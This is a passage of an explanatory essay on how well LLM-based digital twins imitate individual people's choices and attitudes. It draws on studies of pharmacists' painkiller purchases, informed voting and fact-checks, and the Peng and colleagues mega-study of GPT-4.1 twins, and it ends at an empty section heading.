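The impossibility also depends on the expected-utility rule. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices can often identify both utilities and beliefs in more general models, which allow people to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. But to use this result, a researcher would have to know that Ana's choices follow such a model.

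### What an even split reveals about the person offering it

Choices can be ambiguous even when a dollar is worth the same in every state of the world. The economist Charles Manski shows this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that many people prefer fairness.

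Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers proposers with two possible sets of values. Some care only about their own payoff. Others have a strong preference for fairness, which he represents by multiplying the two players' payoffs together. He combines each with three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With 10 dollars to divide, the offers that maximise expected utility are:

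| What the proposer expects | Offer if only the proposer's own payoff matters | Offer if both payoffs matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rises from 50% at 0 dollars to certainty at 5 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Acceptance rises from 0% at 0 dollars to certainty at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Acceptance rises from 0% at 0 dollars to certainty at 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. A selfish proposer with the beliefs in the last row thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player will accept 5 dollars, so the expected payoff from that offer is 2.50 dollars, compared with 2.40 from offering 4 or 6. But if every proposer learned that the other player had to accept any offer, the selfish ones would offer nothing and the fair-minded ones would still offer 5. A twin that matched a person's even split could therefore make a very different offer from the person under the new rule.

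Economists have often dealt with this ambiguity by assuming that people have "rational expectations", meaning that their probabilities are objectively correct given what they know. Manski finds this implausible in many settings. Young people deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much it would raise their earnings, which labour economists disagree about. They can see what happened to relatives and friends, but not what would have happened if those people had chosen differently.

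A researcher who makes a wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also misjudge their values. In a case Manski describes, students ignore their own ability when they estimate how much they will earn from college, but a researcher assumes that they take it into account. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the students don't care about the earnings.

Ana's shopping could mislead the builder of her twin in the same way. If the builder assumes she knows that the store version works just as well, she seems to be paying 6 dollars for nothing when she buys the brand. The builder might conclude that she cares little about money or loves the packaging. A twin built on that conclusion would keep buying the brand even after Ana read the ingredients and switched to the store version.

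### Asking people what they believe

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. If Ana tells the builder that her chance of falling ill is 20%, the builder can rule out that she puts it at 50%. The builder can then infer from her choices how much more a dollar is worth to her when she is ill. Her stated probability also makes the threshold formula for choosing between two options more useful, because the builder can see how far that probability is from the point where she would switch.

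Many economists distrusted questions that ask people for probabilities, because they trusted what people do more than what they say. When Manski began collecting answers in the early 1990s, sceptics predicted that people would refuse to reply or would say only 0, 50 or 100%. He reports that people were as willing to answer these questions as ordinary attitude questions, and that they used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Juster had already found that consumers' stated chances of buying a product predicted their later purchases better than yes-or-no answers about whether they intended to buy it.

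Numbers also avoid the ambiguity of verbal scales, on which one person's "fairly likely" may be another's "very likely". The Austrian questionnaire asked people to place each statement between "likely" and "unlikely", and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not meet the strict requirements of probability theory. The scores are good enough for comparing groups, but they are not the probabilities required to calculate expected utility.

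A stated probability may still not capture what someone thinks. Manski discusses the possibility that people's beliefs are too vague for a single number, and suggests letting them give a range. If Ana said that the store version had a 40 to 70% chance of working, her range would include the 0.6 threshold from the painkiller example. The builder could not confidently predict whether she would buy it, but would know that the vagueness of her belief was the reason.

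### Agreement that comes from two disagreements

Two agents can also make the same choice while disagreeing about both facts and values. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he criticises the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He argues that their agreement should not count when their reasons for it conflict.

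Mongin's example is a poor country deciding whether it wants a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they would be glad to see it go. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks that an international organisation should not use their agreement to justify paying for it, because the two groups support it for opposite reasons.

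A simple case shows how the disagreements cancel. Option A leads to outcome *c* if some event happens and to outcome *d* if it does not, while option B does the reverse. If *P* is a person's probability for the event, the expected utility of A minus that of B is

(2P − 1) × (u(c) − u(d))

Someone who thinks the event likely (P = 0.8) and likes *c* better by 1 unit prefers A to B by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Someone who thinks it unlikely (P = 0.2) and likes *d* better by 1 unit prefers A by the same amount, since (−0.6) × (−1) = 0.6. If they learned that the event was certain, the first would still choose A, but the second would switch to B.

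Mongin proves that, under Savage's axioms, two people who have different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. A twin could therefore agree with Ana on a long list of questions while differing from her in both beliefs and values. The proof doesn't show how often people meet such choices in daily life.

Mongin was concerned with what a society should do, and his conclusion does not directly apply to twins. If a twin buys the painkiller that Ana wants, she may not care whether it did so for her reasons. A company forecasting that one purchase wouldn't care either. The reasons matter when someone uses the twin's past agreement with Ana as evidence of how it will choose in new situations.

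### What has to match for new decisions

For a twin to be reliable on new decisions, its builder needs to compare its evaluations of outcomes and its beliefs about how each option leads to those outcomes separately, both with Ana's. Otway and Fishbein describe a method that keeps evaluations and beliefs apart. People evaluate an attribute without reference to the thing that has it, for example by rating "being tall" rather than "John is tall". The researcher can then use the same rating for Mary and measure only the belief about her height.

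For Ana, this means asking, without naming any product, how much she values quick relief, saving money and avoiding stomach trouble. Her answers can still apply to a painkiller released next year. But she has no belief yet about whether that painkiller works, so the builder has to ask her later or find another way to estimate what she will believe.

In practice, evaluations can rarely be separated completely from beliefs. The supporters and opponents of nuclear power disagreed about whether control by big government or business was good, but their evaluations may have rested on beliefs about how well such organisations run power stations. If so, the item measures another attitude that itself depends on beliefs. Questions about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, such as staying healthy, have less of this problem.

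Matching probabilities can also hide differences in evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball assumes that the other person drew a black one, so the total is probably one, which is odd. If both say "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even.

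Ana and her twin might both give a new tablet a 50% chance of working, Ana because an ingredient once disagreed with her and the twin because of a disappointing clinical trial. Each has a reason for doubt that the other lacks, so if they shared their reasons, both might think the tablet less likely to work.

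## How much do people's choices change when only their knowledge changes?

Economists have studied many real purchases like Ana's. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compares what pharmacists and other Americans buy for their own headaches. If pharmacists want the same things from a painkiller as everyone else and differ only in what they know, the comparison shows roughly how often an ordinary shopper's well-informed twin would buy something different.

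### Pharmacists and other shoppers

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose, directions and active ingredient. To find out who pays more for the brand, researchers used 2004 to 2011 records from the Nielsen Homescan panel, whose member households scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. The researchers also asked panel members about their occupations and had them pick the active ingredients of five well-known painkillers from a list.

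Respondents identified 59% of the five ingredients on average, and pharmacists identified 89%. Store brands made up 74% of the headache pills that households bought, but 91% in households whose main shopper was a pharmacist. The store-brand share was just over 60% among shoppers who could name none of the ingredients and nearly 85% among those who could name them all.

Prices, shelf displays and incomes also affect these purchases, so the researchers compared shoppers in the same chain, local market and quarter of the year, and adjusted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. With these adjustments, a shopper who knew every ingredient was 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than one who knew none. Pharmacists and doctors were 15 points more likely to buy it than people who worked outside health care.

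If knowledge explains that whole gap, a twin with a pharmacist's knowledge would buy a different painkiller from the person it models about 15 times in 100. The gap is a net figure, so if knowledge also led a few shoppers to switch from the store brand to the national brand, those switches would offset some of the switches in the other direction, and the twin would be wrong more often than that.

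Most of the purchases don't seem to depend on whether shoppers knew the ingredients. Even those who knew none of them usually chose the store brand, perhaps just because it was cheaper. A twin that chose it for its ingredients would still forecast those purchases correctly. Other purchases would be hard to forecast whatever the twin knew, since 52% of households that bought headache remedies more than once bought both store brands and national brands.

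The effect of knowledge also depends on the type of product. Store brands make up 77% of the salt, sugar and baking soda that chefs buy, compared with 60% for all households, a gap that shrinks to 12 points after the same adjustments. Knowing the ingredients of painkillers has no detectable effect on how people buy these groceries. Being a pharmacist or doctor lowers the chance of buying a national brand by about a quarter across 50 kinds of health product, while being a chef lowers it by only 2% on average across 241 kinds of food and drink. Chefs evidently think that many branded foods are worth the extra money, so even a model with a chef's knowledge might make the same choices as an ordinary shopper for most groceries.

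Bronnenberg and colleagues also modeled what would happen if every shopper were as well informed as a pharmacist or doctor while prices stayed the same. In the model, national brands lose half their profits on headache remedies, but shoppers gain only 4% of what they spend on these products. A manufacturer that used such well-informed twins to forecast its sales could therefore make a very costly mistake, while a shopper who let one choose for them would benefit only slightly. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how companies set prices and how tastes vary.

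The model also assumes that knowing more about a product does not change how well it works. But painkillers have brand-related placebo effects, as Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge. If Ana's faith in the brand makes it relieve more of her pain, the store version might really be worse for her, and a twin that chose by ingredients alone would not account for this.

### How people might vote if they knew more

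Political scientists who study elections try to estimate voters' "fully informed" or "enlightened" preferences. In the strongest sense, which Scott Althaus discusses in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, these are the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through the consequences of each option. Nobody can measure those preferences, so researchers estimate how people would vote if they knew as much as the best-informed people in a survey.

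In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been better informed. He measured knowledge by the survey interviewer's rating of how informed each person seemed, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. For each election, he estimated how the vote varied with this rating among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then calculated how likely each voter would have been to choose a given candidate with the highest rating and everything else unchanged.

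Bartels estimated that a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from what it would have been if the voter were fully informed. Some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than he estimated they would have with fully informed voters. In *The Irrational Electorate* (Wilson Quarterly), he describes actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. For example, a voter with a 60% chance of choosing a candidate is halfway between the 50% of a coin flip and the 70% chance they would have if fully informed.

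Althaus applied the same approach to policy opinions, using American election surveys from 1988 and 1992. On some issues the public appeared more progressive than it would have been if everyone were equally well informed, and on others more conservative. Shifting all of a well-informed twin's political answers in one direction therefore wouldn't correct its errors.

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk ran a less demanding test, reported in the same Wilson Quarterly article. They took voters' party loyalties, policy positions and judgements of the candidates as given, even though these may themselves rest on mistakes. About 70% of voters chose the candidate who best matched them, so a twin that shared all these attitudes and always chose the best match would have been wrong about roughly three votes in ten. The test does not establish how many of the voters who chose differently lacked information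 and how many had reasons that the researchers' measure of the best match left out.

Some evidence also suggests that knowledge can make little difference by election day. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon used repeated interviews with the same people. He matched people who were similar at the start of a campaign, then compared those who became better informed with those who did not. In the United States, the two groups had different voting intentions in September but voted alike in November. In the Mexican election of 2000, the groups still differed on election day.

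Sekhon's explanation is that established democracies give inattentive people shortcuts, such as party labels, endorsements and opinion polls. Someone who knows only that her trade union backs a candidate may vote as she would after reading both manifestos. If so, a model that knows far more about the candidates than an American voter does could still predict the vote correctly, if it is late in the campaign. But Sekhon does not claim that these voters choose as they would with perfect information, because attentive and inattentive people may make the same mistakes.

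Bartels's ten points and Sekhon's finding of no difference partly answer different questions. Bartels estimated the effect of moving each voter to the top of the knowledge scale, while Sekhon looked at the effect of what people learned in a few months. An American who starts following the news in September will probably still know much less than the best-informed people in Bartels's surveys. The results could also differ because Bartels's method counted differences in values as effects of knowledge.

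### Informed people may want different things

Suppose that thrifty shoppers both buy store brands and take the time to read labels. They will know more about ingredients than other shoppers do, but their knowledge may have little to do with their purchases. Let *Y*₁ be what a person would choose with some piece of knowledge and *Y*₀ what the same person would choose without it, and let E stand for the average over a group. The gap that a researcher observes between informed and uninformed people is then

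E[Y₁ | informed] − E[Y₀ | uninformed] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | informed] + (E[Y₀ | informed] − E[Y₀ | uninformed])

The first term on the right is the effect of knowledge on the people who have it. The term in brackets is the gap between the two groups if neither had the knowledge. Suppose 80% of label readers and 60% of other people buy the store brand, an observed gap of 20 points. If 70% of the label readers would have bought it without reading the label, only 10 of those points are due to knowledge.

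To address this problem, Bronnenberg and colleagues looked at occupations, partly because people rarely become pharmacists because of their taste in painkillers. They also considered whether free samples or staff discounts explained pharmacists' choices, and still found a gap of 14 points among shoppers who were not in paid work. Health professionals resembled other people in their choices between active ingredients and between tablets and other forms, which makes it more plausible that their tastes are similar in general.

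The researchers then looked only at shoppers who knew all the ingredients and fully agreed that store brands were just as safe. In this group, pharmacists and doctors chose store brands only 3 points more often than people outside health care, down from 15 points, and the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. If the professionals were simply thriftier, the gap should have remained. This is good evidence that knowledge matters, but these shoppers chose store brands 87% of the time overall, which leaves less room for a gap. Some of them may also have concluded that store brands were safe after buying them for years to save money.

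Chefs are 11 points more likely than other people to buy store-brand headache remedies, a gap almost as large as the one for salt and sugar. The researchers suggest that chefs may transfer some of their knowledge from food to medicine. Chefs may instead care less about brands in general, in which case part of the gap for salt and sugar would not come from their knowledge of food.

The studies of voting have the same difficulty. Bartels compared people with similar social and demographic characteristics, but two people of the same age, income and education can want different things from a government. Matching has this limitation too because, as Sekhon explains, it can make two groups alike only in characteristics the researcher has observed.

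People who know more may also be better at using what they know. In *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, Panish (2025) argues that tests of political knowledge partly measure cognitive ability. He cites research showing that people who know more about politics also know more about shopping, sport, popular culture and the rules of the road, and that a single underlying factor accounts for over 80% of the variation in knowledge across such subjects.

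He then examined three nationally representative panels of Americans. Among people with high verbal ability, those who consumed more political information had more stable and ideologically consistent opinions. Among people with low verbal ability, the relationship was often the reverse, particularly on relatively technical issues such as the size of government. Panish does not claim to have shown that information caused these differences, but they are a reason to doubt that giving everyone the same facts would make them resemble today's best-informed citizens.

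Pharmacists similarly know which facts about a medicine matter and how to use them to make a good decision, and Bronnenberg and colleagues cannot separate these skills from knowledge of the ingredients. This makes pharmacists' choices a less reliable guide to what Ana would do after reading one line about the ingredients on a packet. They may be a better guide to how far an unrestricted twin would depart from Ana, because a capable language model has both the facts and practice in using them.

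Researchers can estimate the effect of a fact itself by choosing at random who receives it. Thrifty people, clever people and people with strong political convictions are then about equally common in both groups. The term in brackets is zero on average, even for characteristics that nobody has thought to measure. Statistical adjustment can't guarantee this, because it requires researchers to know which characteristics matter and measure them well.

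### What happens when researchers supply the facts

In an experiment reported in 2001, the political scientist Martin Gilens gave some Americans, chosen at random, specific facts before asking their opinions on government spending. Hearing that the national crime rate had been falling reduced support for spending more on prisons, and hearing that foreign aid took up only a small part of the federal budget reduced support for cutting aid. The effects were greatest among people who already knew a lot about politics, which suggests that general knowledge helped them see what the new facts implied.

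Other experiments changed beliefs without changing the related attitudes. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Some participants read journalists' corrections of misleading claims by Donald Trump. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how they felt about him. In the wider research on fact-checking, corrections also usually make beliefs more accurate among supporters of both parties, although this effect fades with time. The corrections do very little to change opinions of the politician who made the claim.

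Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found a similar result for immigration. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In a series of survey experiments, telling people the correct figure lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes towards immigration. Perhaps people who dislike immigration tend to guess high because they dislike it, in which case correcting their guess wouldn't change how they feel.

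One weakness of random provision is that it measures the average effect on everyone who received the information, including people who already had it. Suppose 59% of shoppers know a painkiller's active ingredient, and learning it makes the others 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand. Telling everyone would raise the share who buy the store brand by only 0.41 × 15 ≈ 6 points. A researcher with a small sample could easily miss that effect, even though the 15-point change would matter a great deal for the twins of people who didn't know.

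People may also fail to absorb or believe what a researcher tells them. In simulated election campaigns that Panish reviews, more complex information helped participants who knew a lot about politics and hindered those who knew little. In another experiment, people who were told they could look facts up later viewed less information but remembered more of it and made better decisions. So a small effect of *providing* information does not prove that *knowing* it would have a small effect. Researchers can check whether the information changed people's beliefs by asking about them afterwards, as Nyhan and colleagues did. A null result is more informative about people's choices if their beliefs changed.

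A fact can also change beliefs about other things. Someone who hears that crime is falling may conclude that current policies are working, or that the interviewer disapproves of prisons. Randomisation shows that hearing the sentence caused the difference in choices, but not which thought the sentence prompted or whether people's values stayed fixed while they considered it. Because the two groups had similar values to begin with, though, an effect on choice is much easier to attribute to the information than in a comparison of pharmacists with other shoppers.

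### Why some facts change choices and others do not

One explanation for these mixed results is that people respond to facts about how to get something they already want, but much less to facts about a side they have already taken. Ana wants to get rid of her headache, and knowing the ingredients lets her do it for less money. Someone who supports Trump because of his party and policies still has those reasons after learning that Trump was wrong about one thing.

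The expectancy-value model may explain this. In the model, when one belief changes, the attitude changes by the size of that change times the evaluation of the attribute the belief is about. Suppose a voter rates one candidate 4 points above another, and honesty has an evaluation of +2. A fact-check reduces the voter's belief that the preferred candidate is honest from 0.7 to 0.5. The rating falls by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the candidate still leads by 3.6 points and the vote doesn't change. Ana's choice, however, depends on little except price and relief, so a change in her belief about relief can easily reverse it.

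Not all the evidence fits this explanation. Everyone with a headache wants relief, yet in a 1983 experiment cited by Bronnenberg and colleagues, telling people that painkillers had similar active ingredients had no discernible effect on which one they chose. Some participants may have known this already. Others may have believed it but still worried about how well the store brand was made. Bronnenberg and colleagues' survey supports the second possibility. Among shoppers who knew the same amount about ingredients, those who fully agreed that store brands were just as safe were 21 points more likely to buy them. Telling people about ingredients may therefore not change what they buy if their choice depends mainly on what they believe about safety.

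Gilens's experiment counts against any version of the explanation that simply contrasts shopping with politics. People often have firm political views on prisons and foreign aid, but the facts still changed their opinions. Those facts did concern means, however. If someone wants more prisons because they think crime is getting worse, learning that it is falling removes a reason for building them. Learning the correct share of immigrants in the population may not affect opinions about immigration in the same way, because those opinions could rest on beliefs about jobs, crime or culture that the figure doesn't change.

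Facts can also change votes when people have few other reasons for choosing. Many American local elections have no party labels on the ballot. In experiments on such contests, people used candidates' race, ethnicity and gender as cues, but even a little information, such as the candidates' occupations, almost eliminated the effects of these cues. This was true even of people with strong racial and gender prejudices. Learning a candidate's occupation is unlikely to have changed those prejudices, so people seem to have voted differently with the same values once they had something else to consider. A twin with extra information about the candidates could therefore be wrong about a person's local vote even if it were right about their presidential vote.

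The contrast between means and sides is a useful first guess, but a builder would do better to ask which beliefs a particular choice depends on. If Ana buys the brand only because she thinks the store version doesn't work, a twin who knows the ingredients will probably buy something different. If she also distrusts the factory, likes the packaging and has always bought the brand, the same knowledge would matter much less, provided the twin had those other reasons too.

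Even a belief that clearly matters may have little influence on what people do. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori, Johannes Stroebel and Stephen Utkus surveyed investors about the returns they expected from shares and compared the answers with records of their actual portfolios. When one investor's expected return was a percentage point higher than another's, the share of the portfolio in stocks was only about 0.7 points higher on average. A simple textbook rule predicts a much stronger relationship:

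share in stocks = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If a person has a risk aversion of 4 and stock returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the person's share in stocks by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04) = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points.

These investors presumably all wanted to make money, so facts about how to do that should have mattered. But the comparison is observational, and people who expect high returns may also differ in how much risk they will accept. Survey answers also measure expectations only roughly. Still, portfolios followed beliefs more closely among people who traded often, paid attention to their accounts and felt confident in their expectations, which suggests that inattention and doubt explain part of the weak response.

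The researchers also followed the same investors over time. Changes in an investor's expectations did not predict when the investor would trade, but when the investor did trade, they helped predict whether it was a purchase or a sale and how large it was. A twin that adjusted its portfolio as soon as its expectations changed would therefore forecast many trades that never happened, even if its expectations always matched the investor's.

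## Do digital twins know only what their people know?

The pharmacists showed that extra knowledge can change what a person buys, but none of them was trying to shop as somebody else would. A digital twin is told to imitate a particular person and is given hundreds of that person's answers. If those answers reveal roughly how much the person knows, the model might be able to avoid using knowledge the person lacks.

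Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested this in 19 studies of people and their twins, with the questions and analyses registered in advance. The revised version of the paper is titled *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* reports that the journal is *Science Advances* and that 1,784 people took part. All came from Toubia and colleagues' Twin-2K-500 panel, so each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing news stories to applying for jobs. Each twin ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and answered the same version of each survey as its person.

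The prompt included an instruction to answer "while accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", so the lack of such an instruction can't explain any knowledge the twins showed beyond what their people had. The earlier answers also included 85 questions testing cognitive ability, which gave the model evidence of how well each person reasoned.

### How the researchers scored the twins

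For each answer, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If Ana answers 2 on a seven-point scale and her twin answers 4, they are 2 points apart out of a possible 6, and the accuracy is 0.67. Averaged over people and outcomes, the twins scored 0.748. That sounds high until one sees what the same model scored with less information about each person:

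| What the model had about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model, answers picked at random | 0.629 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 |

Giving the model a person's answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and preferences raised its score by 0.002 over what it achieved with details such as age, income and party, a gain that could be due to chance. This measure favors guesses near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a proxy that always chose the midpoint would be off by a quarter of the range on average, and would score 0.75 without knowing anything about the people.

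Some researchers divide a twin's accuracy by how well people reproduce their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues cite figures of 88% for the original Twin-2K-500 twins and 85% for the interview-based twins that Park and colleagues tested on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. In the Twin-2K-500 panel, people who answered the same questions twice had an accuracy of 0.817 against themselves. Dividing by that figure gives the mega-study's twins 92%, but it also gives random answers 77%. (The retest used different questions, so these percentages are rough.)

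The second measure was the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question, which averaged about 0.20. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too, even if the twins' numbers are off. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both say 3, while twins built from all the answers might say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. Detailed personal data did improve this correlation. Park and colleagues reported higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that version just by giving higher ratings to the things nearly everyone rates higher.

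Neither average is good evidence about knowledge, since most of the 164 outcomes have no right answer. A third comparison is more suggestive, because it shows that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal data than to those of their people. The average difference was 0.175 of the scale from the model and 0.252 from the people. A twin asked a question of fact would therefore probably give the model's answer.

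### The fees study

One of the 19 studies measured both knowledge and attitudes. It concerned the surcharges that American businesses add to an advertised price, such as a hotel's resort fee or a car rental company's "concession recovery fee". The researchers chose 19 fees from seven industries and showed 400 people six fees each, all from different industries.

For each fee, participants first picked the best of four definitions. The survey then showed them whether they were right and what the correct definition was. Next, they said whether they had heard of the fee before, and then rated how fair it was for businesses to charge it, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The survey ended with two questions about whether the government should regulate pricing.

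People chose the right definition 51.75% of the time, and their twins did so 99.88% of the time. Across 2,400 questions, that comes to about 1,158 wrong answers from the people and three from the twins. Real ignorance was probably more widespread than the human score suggests, because someone guessing blindly among four definitions is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know guessed blindly, only about 36% of the answers reflected knowledge:

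(0.5175 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Yet the average fairness rating was 3.28 for people and 3.27 for twins. The twins seemed to know far more about the fees than people did while sharing their attitudes towards them, which makes this the closest real case to the example of Ana and her twin.

However, the order of the questions spoils the comparison. People learned what each fee was for before they rated it, so the ratings come from informed people and informed twins. Their agreement can't show that ignorance makes no difference to attitudes. Testing that would have required a second group who rated the fees before learning the definitions.

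The twins' near-perfect score may also partly reflect correct definitions they were shown. The researchers converted each survey into text, removed the participant's answers and gave it to the twin, but they don't say whether the text included the corrections that people saw. If it did, a twin could have read the right definition further down the page, and its score would be weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand. GPT-4.1 very likely knew most of these definitions anyway, but 99.88% isn't a precise measure of that knowledge.

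Nobody in the study chose between products either. Suppose one hotel charges 140 dollars plus a 30-dollar resort fee, and another charges 160 with no fee. Ana assumes she can decline the resort fee because she doesn't swim, so she books the first. Her twin has the information that resort fees are mandatory, so it books the second. Both could still have rated the fairness of resort fees a 3 in a survey. If the survey had corrected Ana's mistake first, as this study's did, she would have booked the second hotel too, which would have hidden the twin's failure to predict her original choice.

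### What the matching averages conceal

The average of 3.27 also hides errors in both directions. On seven of the 19 fees, the twins' average was clearly different from the people's:

| Fee | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket delivery | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Ticket order processing | 3.05 | 3.48 |
| Moving into a rented apartment | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Toll transponder in a rental car | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Express food delivery | 3.64 | 3.00 |
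| Hospital facility | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Foreign card transaction | 4.30 | 3.86 |

The twins rated the first three fees as fairer than people did, and the other four as less fair. Over all 19 fees, their ratings were typically off by 0.32 points, but the errors almost exactly cancelled out, much as the Austrian officials' mistakes about opponents of nuclear power did. A company using these twins to find out which of its fees annoyed customers most would get a poor answer. The fee for ticket delivery, which can include electronic delivery under the definition, was among those people resented most, but the twins rated it fairer than most of the others.

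The twins also disagreed with one another much less than people did. People's average ratings had a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 0.62 for the twins' ratings. Many people think surcharges are outrageous and some think they are perfectly reasonable, but few twins took either view.

Whether Ana's twin would rate a fee as Ana herself does depends on the person-by-person correlation, which Peng and colleagues don't report for fairness. Their other figures make it possible to estimate. For ticket delivery, the statistical test comparing people with their twins implies that the gap between a person and their twin had a standard deviation of about 1.70. The people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.56 and the twins' had one of 0.91. If *r* is the correlation, then

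1.70² ≈ 1.56² + 0.91² − 2r × 1.56 × 0.91

which gives an *r* of about 0.13. The same calculation for all seven fees in the table gives values from roughly 0 to 0.33, with an average of about 0.14. (For the other fees, the averages are too close together for the rounded figures to be of use.) A correlation based on each person's average over six fees might be higher, because averaging removes some of the noise. But for a single fee, knowing what Ana's twin thinks says very little about what Ana thinks.

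Another of the 19 studies shows the same pattern. In it, 357 people rated how fair it was to advertise a snack to women only, or to everyone. People and twins gave similar ratings on average, but the correlation between their individual ratings was 0.13. On a nine-point scale, 63% of the twins answered 7, compared with 20% of the people.

On regulation, even the averages differed, with the twins more in favour of government rules on pricing than their people were. Conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did in both groups, but support fell more than twice as steeply among the twins. By then the participants had learned what all their fees were for, so ignorance of the definitions can't explain the difference. The twins seem to have relied on what conservatives and liberals typically think.

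The fees study is weaker evidence of matched attitudes than its headline result suggests, because the twins matched the average person's view of fees in general, and a single number would also have matched that.

### An attitude that may depend on trust

A study of online advertising suggests that people and their twins can give different answers when they hold different beliefs and nobody corrects them. About 1,200 people each read a description of one way of showing advertisements and rated how far it violated their privacy, with 1 meaning "not at all". People's average rating was 1.74 when the description said there were no advertisements or tracking, and 2.66 when it described contextual advertising, which depends only on the page a visitor is looking at. Every twin answered 1 in both cases.

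The twins' answers follow from the descriptions, since it is hard to see how a website that doesn't track people violates their privacy. Perhaps people gave higher ratings because they didn't believe the descriptions, or because they didn't understand how contextual advertising differs from advertising that tracks them. In either case, people and their twins would have differed in attitude because they held different beliefs about the website.

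Another explanation, from Peng and colleagues, is that language models tend to treat technology as safe and under human control. The twins were also more comfortable than people with employers using algorithms to screen job applicants. Asking people whether they believed the description would help distinguish the two explanations. If those who believed it also answered 1, the twins were too trusting. If they still felt that their privacy had been violated, the twins had people's values wrong.

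### Having a fact and acting on it

The twins' extra knowledge is not always the main reason they behave differently. In another study, people answered questions about Netflix and TikTok, including how the platforms choose what to recommend. Of the Netflix users, 93.1% knew that the recommendations depend on what a person has watched, compared with 99.7% of their twins. They differed far more in what they said they did about it. Only 54.3% of people said they used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons to influence future recommendations, compared with 99.5% of twins. When Netflix showed them something they didn't want to see again, 31.1% of people reacted strategically, for example by scrolling past it faster than usual, compared with 93.9% of twins.

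The missing fact can account for only a small part of this gap, because most people know that Netflix tracks what they watch, and many don't bother to do anything about it. At most, 6.9% of people didn't know how the recommendations worked. Even if none of them used the buttons strategically, and all of them would start to once they knew, the share of people who do would rise from 54.3% to 61.2%, still 38 points below the twins. A builder who managed to remove this fact from the twins of people who lacked it would therefore correct very little.

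These questions asked people to tick every answer that applied, and someone hurrying through a survey ticks fewer boxes. Some of the gap may therefore come from people filling in the survey less thoroughly than their twins. The twins also ticked nearly five kinds of control they would like over the recommendations, while people ticked about two.

A study of "quantitative intuition", the ability to combine numbers with judgement, doesn't have this problem. Its 1,323 participants first described their habits of thought on a long questionnaire. The twins did fairly well on it. On the 19 items about analytical thinking, the average was 3.58 for people and 3.57 for twins, and the person-by-person correlation was 0.51, far above the average for the mega-study.

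Then the participants had to use these habits. In one problem, they were invited to make a rough estimate from a few pieces of information. Only 59.4% of people were willing to, compared with all but one of the twins. In another, they had to explain what was going wrong at a struggling company. A good answer would combine the data into an explanation instead of just listing them, and 71.5% of people and 99.8% of twins did this. The twins could describe how analytical their people considered themselves, but when they faced an actual problem, nearly all of them handled it the way the researchers considered best.

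A questionnaire may not reveal that a twin knows more than its person. Ana's twin might correctly report that she is bad with numbers and then work out the price per tablet when choosing for her.

Peng and colleagues call this tendency hyper-rationality, and it predates digital twins. They cite 2023 work by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, who used language models to simulate participants in classic experiments and found that the simulated participants could be too accurate. The new result is that the problem persists even when the model has detailed records of a real person's reasoning, including mistakes.

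### When the model knows the experiment

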